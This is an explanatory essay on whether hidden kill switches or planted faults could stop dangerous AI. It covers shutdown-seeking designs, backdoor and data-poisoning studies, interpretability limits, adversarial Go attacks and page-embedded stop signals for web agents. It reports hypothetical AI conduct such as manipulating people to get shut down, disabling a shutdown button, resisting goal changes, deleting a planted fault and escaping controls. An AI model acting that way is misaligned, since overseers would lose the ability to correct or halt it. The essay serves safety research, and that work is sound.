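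They argue that this goal is easier to specify than human welfare, and that developers could train a machine to pursue it by rewarding the machine whenever it presses a shutdown button. The goal also has a natural end, because a machine that has shut down cannot keep checking whether it succeeded. A machine told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has done so, and may use ever more resources making and recounting them to become more certain.

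Soares and colleagues had already objected that a machine with a strong desire for shutdown might do deliberate harm so that its programmers would press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could learn from such misbehaviour. If a machine meant to draw cute animals produced disturbing pictures, they would switch it off and change the next version. They might, for instance, respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the machine enough computing power to keep running but too little to manipulate anyone. This answer seems reasonable for disturbing pictures but less reassuring if the machine's first threat is catastrophic, and Goldstein and Robinson allow that the method might fail for a superintelligent system.

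Training could also go subtly wrong. The machine might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. Even if training succeeds, the machine may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, in which case it would accept being turned off but would not be corrigible in general.

Conitzer develops this idea by giving the machine a secondary goal of useful work, to pursue if shutdown proves impossible. The machine reaches its off switch by breaking out of a deliberately weak inner sandbox, which sits inside an outer one that is as strong as possible. Every dangerous ability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox and to the off switch. If developers fear unrestricted internet access, they could tell the machine about a web page they have set up to open the inner sandbox on a single visit. If they fear manipulation,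 they could provide puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating a person.

He then asks when this arrangement would guarantee that nobody ever creates a dangerous system. His informal proof needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system that has reached the lesser set, but not the dangerous one, before they try anything more powerful.
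- That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building more powerful systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. A sudden leap in ability would violate the second, and training that gave the system some other goal would violate the third.

He is more hopeful about the scheme as an addition to other safety methods, because developers can still make the secondary goal as safe as they know how. Even then, he doubts that anyone could prove the addition harmless without assuming that people really want to shut down every system whose abilities make them uncomfortable, since an unrestrained system might have turned out well by luck.

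The scheme could be a bad idea if people treated each shutdown as a nuisance, strengthened the inner sandbox and restarted the machine. It could also be dangerous if society came to depend on a machine that later escaped for the first time. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that a machine either solves at once or never solves, so that any shutdown comes early. The machine might also delay its shutdown or shut down destructively, so he would tell it to shut down quickly and gracefully, though he admits that such instructions are hard to specify.

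Unlike a planted weakness, this design needs no secret trigger and no one to send it. But it works only if engineers can give the machine the goal they intend, so unless they are confident of that, they cannot rely on the machine having shutdown as its goal. If they are confident, they may not need a planted fault.

### Whether a superintelligence could have a usable flaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who worked on *Corrigibility*, are pessimistic about all of these approaches. The online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* with "No". It uses the phrase "Hollywood logic" for the idea that a superintelligence must have some critical flaw, such as being unable to understand love.

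Another page of the supplement, *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, gives fuller reasons, arguing that a great advantage need not come with a matching defect. Its example is a set of imaginary films, made by dodos, about humans arriving on Mauritius. In the films, the humans' intelligence causes them so much existential angst that they freeze, and the dodos peck them to death. In reality, human intelligence brought no weakness that offset the advantage of their guns.

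*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also in the supplement, has a real example. In 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue and wrote that he had avoided giving it any concrete goal to calculate towards, because it drifted without one. The weakness was genuine, but it helped him for only one match. When he lost to Deep Blue the next year, the computer still had no human-like intuition about positions, but it searched so many moves that it didn't need any.

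These arguments are persuasive against people who hope that a flaw will turn up, but they do not address a flaw that engineers plant on purpose. Planting one requires no belief that strengths and weaknesses must balance. People understood Deep Blue's code in full, as the supplement notes. Its programmers could therefore have added a line that made it resign if the pieces ever formed one bizarre pattern, and it would still have beaten Kasparov. This part of the case does not refute Casper's hypothesis that a highly capable agent can have an exploitable flaw, although Deep Blue, unlike the machines that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, could not examine its own program.

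The supplement's general discussion of safeguards offers a better argument against planted faults. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* points out that developers need safeguards most when a system's goals are wrong, and that such a system has an incentive to get around them. The skill that lets it solve hard problems also helps it do this. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a machine that can read and edit its own code and finds the section that would replace its current goal with the goal of shutting down. By default, the machine deletes that section. It would have the same reason to delete a planted weakness.

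The machine would first have to recognise the weakness, though. Code that responds to a shutdown button has an obvious purpose, while a planted fault might look like any other part of the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a real AI would not necessarily consist of legible code, but the planted-weakness proposal assumes a legible machine, which strengthens their argument. They also doubt that engineers will have such a machine, and in *Why not just read the AI’s thoughts?* they stress how far researchers are from reading what goes on inside current systems.

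They do not favour a declared switch instead. They expect that training a system to be corrigible would produce behaviour that looks right in training but goes wrong as the system becomes more intelligent, and they say corrigibility "doesn't seem like a live possibility today". Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who shares much of their pessimism, sees making corrigibility a system's only goal as a possible but risky route. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. He also wants to stop the race to superintelligence, which would make it less urgent to work out how to halt a superintelligence.

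A planted fault that would probably fail against a superintelligence could still be worth including if it had no drawbacks, since even a small chance of stopping a catastrophe is valuable. Opponents of planting one therefore also need evidence of drawbacks, such as accidental shutdowns, theft of the trigger, or false confidence that leads developers to take greater risks.

### The facts in dispute

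Much of the disagreement between proponents and those who call the fault redundant is about how often the errors that make a machine dangerous would also disable the fault. Researchers could test this on a small scale. One team could build errors into several machines, and a second team, unaware of the errors, could plant faults and count how many triggers still worked. If most did, the fault would be useful even to engineers who had also installed a declared switch.

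A declared off switch would need less backup if engineers could make a machine reliably accept shutdown and pass that disposition on to every system it built. The mathematical work shows why simple designs fail, but not whether training could produce such a disposition or whether it would last as the machine became more capable.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the decisive issue is whether a machine could become dangerous before it could find and remove the fault. If so, the trigger would be both necessary and effective for a time. If machines became dangerous and able to remove the fault at the same time, the fault would work only on machines that people could probably stop by other means. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

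## How far a machine can be made inspectable

Engineers can understand a machine at any of three levels:

- Reading: they can say what a part of the machine does.
- Prediction: they can say how the machine will behave if they change that part.
- Proof: they can show that the change has no other effect, whatever the input.

To plant a weakness, engineers must at least be able to predict the effect of their change, because they have to know that the trigger will halt the machine. Reading the machine's internal activity is not enough. Researchers often find activity inside a network that tracks some fact, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the network may not use that information, so altering it might do nothing.

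A guarantee requires proof. Let f be the original machine, f′ the machine with the fault and t the trigger. The engineers would have to show that

f′(x) = f(x) for every input x that does not contain t, and

f′(x) = halt for every input x that contains t.

Because it covers every input, this is much stricter than Chen's definition of a backdoor.

### One line in a scheduling program

Consider a short program that decides which job a computer should run next:

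1. Read the list of waiting jobs.
2. If any job has the name "violet-anvil-92", stop the program.
3. Find the job with the earliest deadline.
4. Run that job, remove it from the list and go back to line 1.

Line 2 is the planted fault. If no job has that name, line 2 does nothing, and the program goes on to line 3 with the list unchanged. If a job does have the name, the program stops before it reaches line 3. These two cases cover every possible list, so the engineer has proved both parts of the guarantee without running a test.

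The proof still depends on a few facts outside line 2. The program checks names only between jobs, so a job that never finished would keep it from detecting the trigger. The engineer must show that every job ends, or add a time limit. They must also confirm that "stop" ends the program and that no other program will restart it. Each is a definite question about a few lines of code or a known piece of equipment.

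### The same fault in a trained network

Now suppose a team trains a neural network to do the scheduling, and includes examples in which "violet-anvil-92" leads to a halt. Training adjusts a large number of weights slightly, and many of those weights also help the network compare deadlines. Nothing in the network corresponds to line 2. To match the argument about the program, an engineer would have to establish:

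- which weights detect the name, and which turn the detection into a halt
- that the detection works wherever the name appears, in a list of any length
- that no similar name, or combination of ordinary names, has the same effect
- that learning the trigger has not changed how the network orders other jobs.

Tests can support these claims but not prove them. If a million randomly chosen lists cause no false halt, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. A scheduler handling ten million lists a day could still halt wrongly about 30 times a day.

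Even this limit applies only while the lists resemble the ones in the test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a safety driver intervening. That record might stop being a good guide if other people drove more aggressively around such cars. An emergency is also likely to differ from the conditions in which engineers tested the trigger.

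### Machines built from proved parts

One response is to make powerful machines more like the scheduling program. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, then converting these into ordinary code with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy "will generally not be neural networks".

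They argue that this need not make the systems weaker, because the advantage of neural networks is in learning. Once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as well. People would not have to understand the proofs, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. One checker for a standard system of mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. An AI could therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as people controlled the checker.

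The doubtful step is converting the network to code. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a machine could write out what it knows, or that a second AI could extract that knowledge from the machine's network. They concede that the first method may need human-level general intelligence, which some researchers think would come too late. Both methods assume that the network contains an algorithm compact enough to write down. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues aim to explain networks completely, but in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) they acknowledge that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

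Provable systems might contain deliberate weaknesses. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that sensors and motors could include fuses that disable them, so that an adversary cannot take them over. They warn that an attacker could use the same fuses to disable the equipment.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. A successful check can prove at least some claims about the AI's behaviour, even when nobody understands its internal workings.

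Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no measurable guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much it has left unexamined. They admit that this takes much specialised work even for fairly simple properties of software.

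A proof is also only as good as its world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is only about 37 per cent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real machine with general intelligence would stay close to its original goal. He thinks such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary machine that needed an infeasible amount of computing power.

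Goertzel's objection is strong against a proof that a machine will never harm anyone, because that proof needs a model of people and society. It is weaker against a proof that a trigger halts a program, which needs only a model of the program and its hardware. Engineers have completed proofs on that smaller scale. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which Tegmark and Omohundro say took "gargantuan effort". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 withstood testers' sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She adds that the effort of proof has historically grown steeply with system size.

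Ammann directs a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aims to reduce this effort. In 2024, under its first director, David Dalrymple, the programme set out to show that frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement was less likely, and the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme's planners expected.

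The programme now builds tools that let AI agents write and verify software, starting with cybersecurity. It will end in 2027, and ARIA is accepting proposals for new projects until 31 October 2026. Ammann lists scheduling software with proved limits on running time as a possible application, which would solve the problem of the job that never finishes. But most of this work would verify the software that AI systems produce, not the systems themselves. Ammann says a direct proof of stability may be out of reach even for a network that controls a power grid. Her programme aims instead to train AI to find a compact mathematical certificate that a simple program could check.

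### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach keeps the neural network but makes it simpler. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had few connections for a researcher to trace.

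They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or "dense", models that predicted text equally well. When they removed only the circuit, the model performed the task badly.

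A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three by hand, taking about one researcher-day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another, then carries the type of mark to the point where the quotation should close.

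This is an unusually complete reading, but the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. An engineer who altered these components to change how the model closes quotations might also change whatever the other 32 connections do.

Gao and colleagues used the circuit for closing lists to test whether they could predict the model's errors from its mechanism. The model decides whether one list sits inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make a simple list look nested, and that a very long list would dilute the average until a nested list looked simple. Both changes fooled the model, and the very long list also fooled dense models of similar ability.

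A network might learn to detect a shutdown trigger by the same kind of averaging. The trigger would then work in short tests but fail in a long input, perhaps after the system had been running for days. An engineer could foresee this failure by reading the circuit, but probably not from short tests alone.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to understand existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate internal activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar edit for a second task had a smaller effect. The dense model had only four layers, so this is early evidence that engineers might predict the effect of an edit in a network they cannot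 read directly.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and say these models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

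Explaining a few circuits also leaves most of a model unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore examined weights one at a time across many kinds of text. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text.

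Suppose removing a weight increases the model's error by 10 units. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 7.5 units, and restoring it only everywhere else must undo no more than 2.5. The rule also may not apply to more than half the text, because a rule that covered all of it would meet the first two conditions without explaining anything.

In two sparse models, 15 per cent and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Many of the failures probably matter little, because some weights have effects too small to measure. But even among weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed in the sparse models. The limit on damage elsewhere is a looser version of the requirement that a planted fault change nothing else. It allows some side effects, which are measured only on a sample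 of text.

Later testbeds are also small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes five-layer models trained on simple stories and acknowledges that the models' limited capacity restricts how abstract their concepts can be.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, report a kind of readability that takes much less computation, in a larger model. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and a layer of concepts between the main network and the output. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand and trained the model to use them. The layer makes up 4 per cent of the model, and its arithmetic lets researchers calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of a possible next word. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

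Madsen and colleagues also found that their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew, the reverse of what many researchers would expect. The company produced these results itself, using its own measures. If the results are correct, an engineer could connect one concept to a halt command and calculate exactly how strongly it would push the model to stop. But the concept becomes active depending on billions of weights below the concept layer, which the layer does not explain. The engineer could therefore check the last step of the shutdown fault, but not whether the trigger would reliably activate it.

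### What researchers can read in frontier models

For the most capable models, researchers mostly have partial explanations constructed after training. Gao and colleagues discuss one leading method, circuit tracing, which researchers have used to find circuits for various behaviours in models offered to the public. It involves following links between "features", which are patterns of internal activity that people can often interpret. The method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and researchers need a separate trace for each prompt to get a clean circuit. A trace can therefore explain how a trigger worked in one conversation without showing that it will work in the next.

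Some leading researchers have given up on fully explaining such models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work, in which directly adjusting a Claude model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Engineers can thus sometimes make useful changes to a model without knowing in detail how it works, although those changes may have side effects they haven't noticed.

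On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, praised probes as a boring technique that works. Probes are simple tools that detect particular information in a model's internal activity. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and says the problem is not "completely doomed". But his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The methods Nanda favours could help a key holder decide whether to send a trigger, but they would not prove that the trigger works.

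Complete understanding is difficult even in tiny networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* offers them as hard test cases for fully understanding networks. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They argue that models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

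Gao and colleagues explained circuits in far larger networks, but they explained only a few of the things a model does, while ARC wants to explain all of them. A promise that a planted fault will have no side effects is a claim about the entire model, so ARC's standard is closer to what such a guarantee would have to meet.

### Which machines qualify today

Engineers can read short hand-written programs and formally verified software such as seL4, predict what they will do, and prove properties of them. Such software can control dangerous equipment, but it doesn't form plans to avoid being switched off. Its engineers can install a declared off switch and prove that it works, so a deliberate weakness would add little.

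Researchers can read small sparse networks and make some predictions about them, but only for selected behaviours. These networks can complete only short pieces of code or simple stories, so nobody needs a safety backstop against them. Steerling-8B is more capable, but only its final layer can be calculated exactly, and its main network remains about as hard to read as any other.

Frontier models and the agents built on them are the systems that might need a backstop, and some have already got past their developers' controls. Developers can train a backdoor into such a model and test it thousands of times, but they cannot yet understand the model's internals well enough to predict when the backdoor will fail, let alone prove that it has no other effect. No publicly documented system is both inspectable enough to meet the proposal's premise and capable enough to need a planted weakness.

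Engineers could avoid the problem by putting the fault somewhere easier to inspect than the model. The harness that runs an agent is ordinary code, so they could check a hidden stop there much as they would check line 2 of the scheduling program. But the stop would do nothing if the model ran in a different harness. Hardware is more promising, because the model cannot run without it. Dalrymple and colleagues include chips with a provable remote kill switch among the projects that could succeed soon, since the proof would not require anyone to understand the model. Such a switch could work without being kept secret.

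## Whether the fault lasts and stops the right machine

A fault in a trained model is a pattern in the weights, which developers change whenever they train the model further, whereas a switch in a chip stays where engineers put it. The robustness objection is that such a fault may disappear before anyone needs it, fail when the key holder sends the trigger, or halt a system that was doing no harm. No machine is yet both inspectable and dangerous enough for a direct test, so the evidence comes from backdoors in ordinary language models, a flaw in Go-playing programs, text that stops web agents, and kill switches in engineered microbes.

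### How few examples plant a fault

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a few hundred corrupted documents can affect a language model that trains on hundreds of billions of words. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

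The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the results' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor. In the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

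Developers control all their training data and could add far more than 250 documents, so a model's size alone should not stop them from planting a fault. Making an agent produce gibberish is also fairly close to shutting it down, because it can't issue working commands. But the model produces gibberish only while the trigger is in its input, so a harness that cleared the input and started again might get a working agent back.

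Souly and colleagues also trained a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The model kept to English when they used phrases that only resembled the trigger, which is encouraging about the risk of false triggers. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the corrupted examples, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

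### What further training does to a backdoor

Earlier work had suggested that some backdoors survive later training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a backdoor that made models produce gibberish remained after alignment training when 0.1 per cent of the initial training data was corrupt. Without the trigger, the models behaved like clean ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive safety training, especially in larger models. Souly and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, partly because neither study tested backdoors planted during initial training in large models trained on realistic amounts of text.

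Recent results show that ordinary backdoors fade a good deal with retraining. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) retrained models first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted and then on unrelated tasks. Standard backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness, while one the researchers had designed to last kept more than 99 per cent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple retraining removes many backdoors but a few survive several rounds, though with triggers that might look odd in real use.

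The model's response to the trigger fades because new training data without the trigger does nothing to reinforce it, and updates made for other purposes can overwrite it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for agents, reported in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three models that write software, then trained the models further in two stages, as a developer would. The models first learned from examples of successful work, then went through reinforcement learning, in which they attempted tasks and received a reward for good results.

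The trigger worked in all 100 test situations immediately after planting. After the first stage, its success rate fell to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates little, to 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Zhan and colleagues also made a version designed to last. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it worked 74 per cent of the time after the first stage and 76 per cent after the second, but in the other two models it ended at only 22 and 36 per cent.

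A key holder may not be able to make up for a weak trigger by sending it repeatedly, because the attempts may not be independent. If they were, and each had a 20 per cent chance of working, 21 attempts would give a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success, since 0.8<sup>21</sup> is about 0.009. Zhan and colleagues tried each situation once, so their figures don't show whether the trigger works occasionally everywhere or reliably in a few places. Position clearly mattered in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the ordinary backdoor worked 20 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but only 2 per cent when it appeared at the earliest possible point.

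The largest model also became worse at programming after the researchers planted the backdoor, solving 6.7 per cent of a standard set of tasks, down from 33.7 per cent. The trigger itself may not be the cause, since further training on clean examples of the same general kind left the model just as weak. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether a planted weakness can meet Casper's condition of subtlety, which is that it should do little harm to normal performance.

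These are all studies of attacks, where the people who retrain the model don't know about the backdoor. Developers who had planted a fault could test it after every update and replant it if it had weakened. Fading is therefore mostly a maintenance problem while the developers control the model. It becomes much more serious if someone else retrains a copy or the machine retrains itself, because the developers can't test a model they no longer hold.

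### A flaw that outlasted attempts to remove it

Weaknesses that nobody planted can be harder to remove. The best example is in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The strongest Go programs have been far better than any human for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beat one of them, KataGo, with moves that a competent amateur could easily counter. The attacker leads KataGo to form a loop of stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

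This is strong evidence for Casper's hypothesis that a machine can be highly skilled and still make a blunder that an adversary can induce. The blunder might also seem easy to correct, since people can explain it to a beginner.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that showed the attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against it, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with only a slight change of strategy.

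The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender won 81 per cent of games. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the looping attack beat that too.

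Tseng and colleagues' attacker won 56 per cent of games against the most recent KataGo network they tested, from May 2024, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times as much per move as it needs for superhuman play. Later versions may have improved, but nothing in these results suggests that the flaw was close to disappearing.

KataGo's general flaw lasted, but the original attack stopped working once KataGo had trained against it. A planted weakness could likewise last while the key holder's one recorded trigger stopped working. To find a new trigger, the key holder would need a current copy of the program. Tseng and colleagues had one, and Casper's predictor would need one too.

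The flaw can also shrink when a machine puts more effort into a decision. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move won 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. Another attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo's search increased sixteenfold, as the research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board*. Developers who tested such a weakness on a modest computer could therefore be badly wrong about how it would work on a machine that had acquired more computing power. A fault triggered by one exact string would not depend on a misjudgement in the same way, so the Go results are a weaker guide to it.

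### Text that stops web agents

A stop signal must also leave systems running if they are doing no harm. Lee and colleagues measured how well text in web pages could do this in KillBench, their benchmark for halting misused agents. They gave agents 550 harmful requests on test websites, in eight categories that included harassment and the collection of personal data, and 250 legitimate tasks. The second page each agent opened contained one of four stop signals. A harmful run counted as halted only if the agent stopped when it first encountered the signal, before doing anything harmful.

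Web agents tend to treat text on a page as something to act on. The signals exploit this weakness, which researchers found rather than planted. KillBench therefore shows how selective a found weakness can be, and a planted one might be more or less selective.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were:

| Signal | Harmful runs halted | Legitimate tasks completed | Cost per halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% | – |
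| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |
| Direct command | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
| Legal warning | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
| Computer-optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |

AutoGuard, which Lee and colleagues found by automated search, had the best balance. Its cost per halt is the drop in legitimate success divided by the share of harmful runs halted:

(78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 = 56.66 / 49.96 = 1.13.

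AutoGuard lowered success on legitimate tasks by 1.13 percentage points for each percentage point of harmful runs it halted. The direct command halted slightly more harmful runs, but almost no legitimate tasks succeeded when it was used.

The ratio of 1.13 compares rates, not numbers of runs, and most agents are presumably doing legitimate work. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 runs are harmful. AutoGuard would halt about 50 of them and spoil about 56,600 legitimate tasks, or more than 1,100 for each harmful run it stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only on pages where misuse would do the most damage, such as payment pages. This could limit a website's losses, but legitimate customers use those pages too.

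The 49.96 per cent figure may also overstate the signal's effect. Without the signal, GPT-5.2 completed only 37.80 per cent of harmful runs because it often refused by itself, so it might eventually have abandoned some of the runs that AutoGuard halted. Lee and colleagues also ensured that every agent that reached the second page received the signal, whereas a real agent might never visit a page that carries it. They ran each test once and measured the effect on legitimate work only for GPT-5.2.

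Reliability also varied between models. Among runs that reached a signal, the four signals halted an average of 46.2 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 8.9 per cent with Google's Gemma 4. All four signals worked less well on agents whose operators had prepared them to resist. Someone who relied on this kind of weakness would not know in advance whether the next dangerous system had it.

Planted backdoors look far more precise. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor never activated in 100 situations without the trigger. But that sample is too small to rule out a false activation rate of 2 or 3 per cent, which would be far too high for a model in constant use.

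Even a perfectly precise fault, which responds only to its trigger, would halt any copy of the model that read the trigger, whether dangerous or harmless. The key holder therefore has to target the dangerous copy by choosing where to send the trigger. If one copy had escaped and nobody knew where it was, the key holder might post the trigger on websites it was likely to read. Every well-behaved copy that visited those sites would halt too, perhaps in the middle of work that people depended on. An outsider who learned the trigger could halt well-behaved copies on purpose.

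### Kill switches in living cells

Biologists have more experience than computer scientists with building a deliberate weakness into something that multiplies and changes. A genetic kill switch is a set of genes that makes an engineered microbe die on command, or when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Such switches could remove a bacterial treatment from a patient's gut or keep an industrial yeast from spreading in the wild.

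*Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (Rottinghaus, Ferreiro et al., 2022) describes a kill switch built into a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Guide molecules direct an enzyme called Cas9 to cut the bacterium's genome at chosen places. Another protein keeps the cell from making the enzyme or the guides until researchers add a particular chemical. A bacterium can repair a cut using an intact copy of its genome as a template, so the switch must cut every copy to kill the cell.

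The first versions of the switch left between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 cells alive. The killing was most effective after an hour and a half, but an hour later survivors with broken switches appeared to be repopulating the culture. When the researchers sequenced survivors, they found most of the mutations in the genes for Cas9, particularly in the stretch of DNA that responds to the chemical trigger.

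They responded by adding backup parts. Four copies of the Cas9 gene reduced survival about tenfold, and the guide molecules then became the main point of failure. Adding a second guide brought survival below the initial test's detection limit, but this version also killed many cells when the chemical was absent. After they adjusted it to stop these false triggers, fewer than 1 in 400 million cells survived.

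The US National Institutes of Health recommend a limit of 1 surviving cell in 100 million. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* points out that two litres of culture can hold 100 billion cells, so a switch that just met this strict limit could leave 1,000 alive. With enough food, a single survivor would have more than 100 million descendants after 27 doublings.

Other measurements vary widely. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports escape rates of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million for a related safeguard, in which bacteria die unless someone supplies a certain chemical. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* notes that researchers have no standard way to describe or measure escape, which makes comparisons difficult.

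### Why cells without the switch take over

Mutations break all kinds of genes, but breaking a kill switch gives a cell a particular advantage. When the switch is triggered, only cells with broken switches survive. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that the toxic genes are usually slightly active even when the switch is off, which harms the cells that carry them. Cells that have lost the switch therefore grow faster and gradually become the majority before anyone has used it.

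A small leak can matter a great deal. Suppose one cell in 100 million has lost the switch, and such cells multiply 10 per cent more per generation than the rest. They will equal the others in number after about 193 generations, because 1.1<sup>193</sup> is about 100 million. This would take 24 days in the cultures that Rottinghaus and colleagues grew, which went through eight generations a day. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it would take more than seven months.

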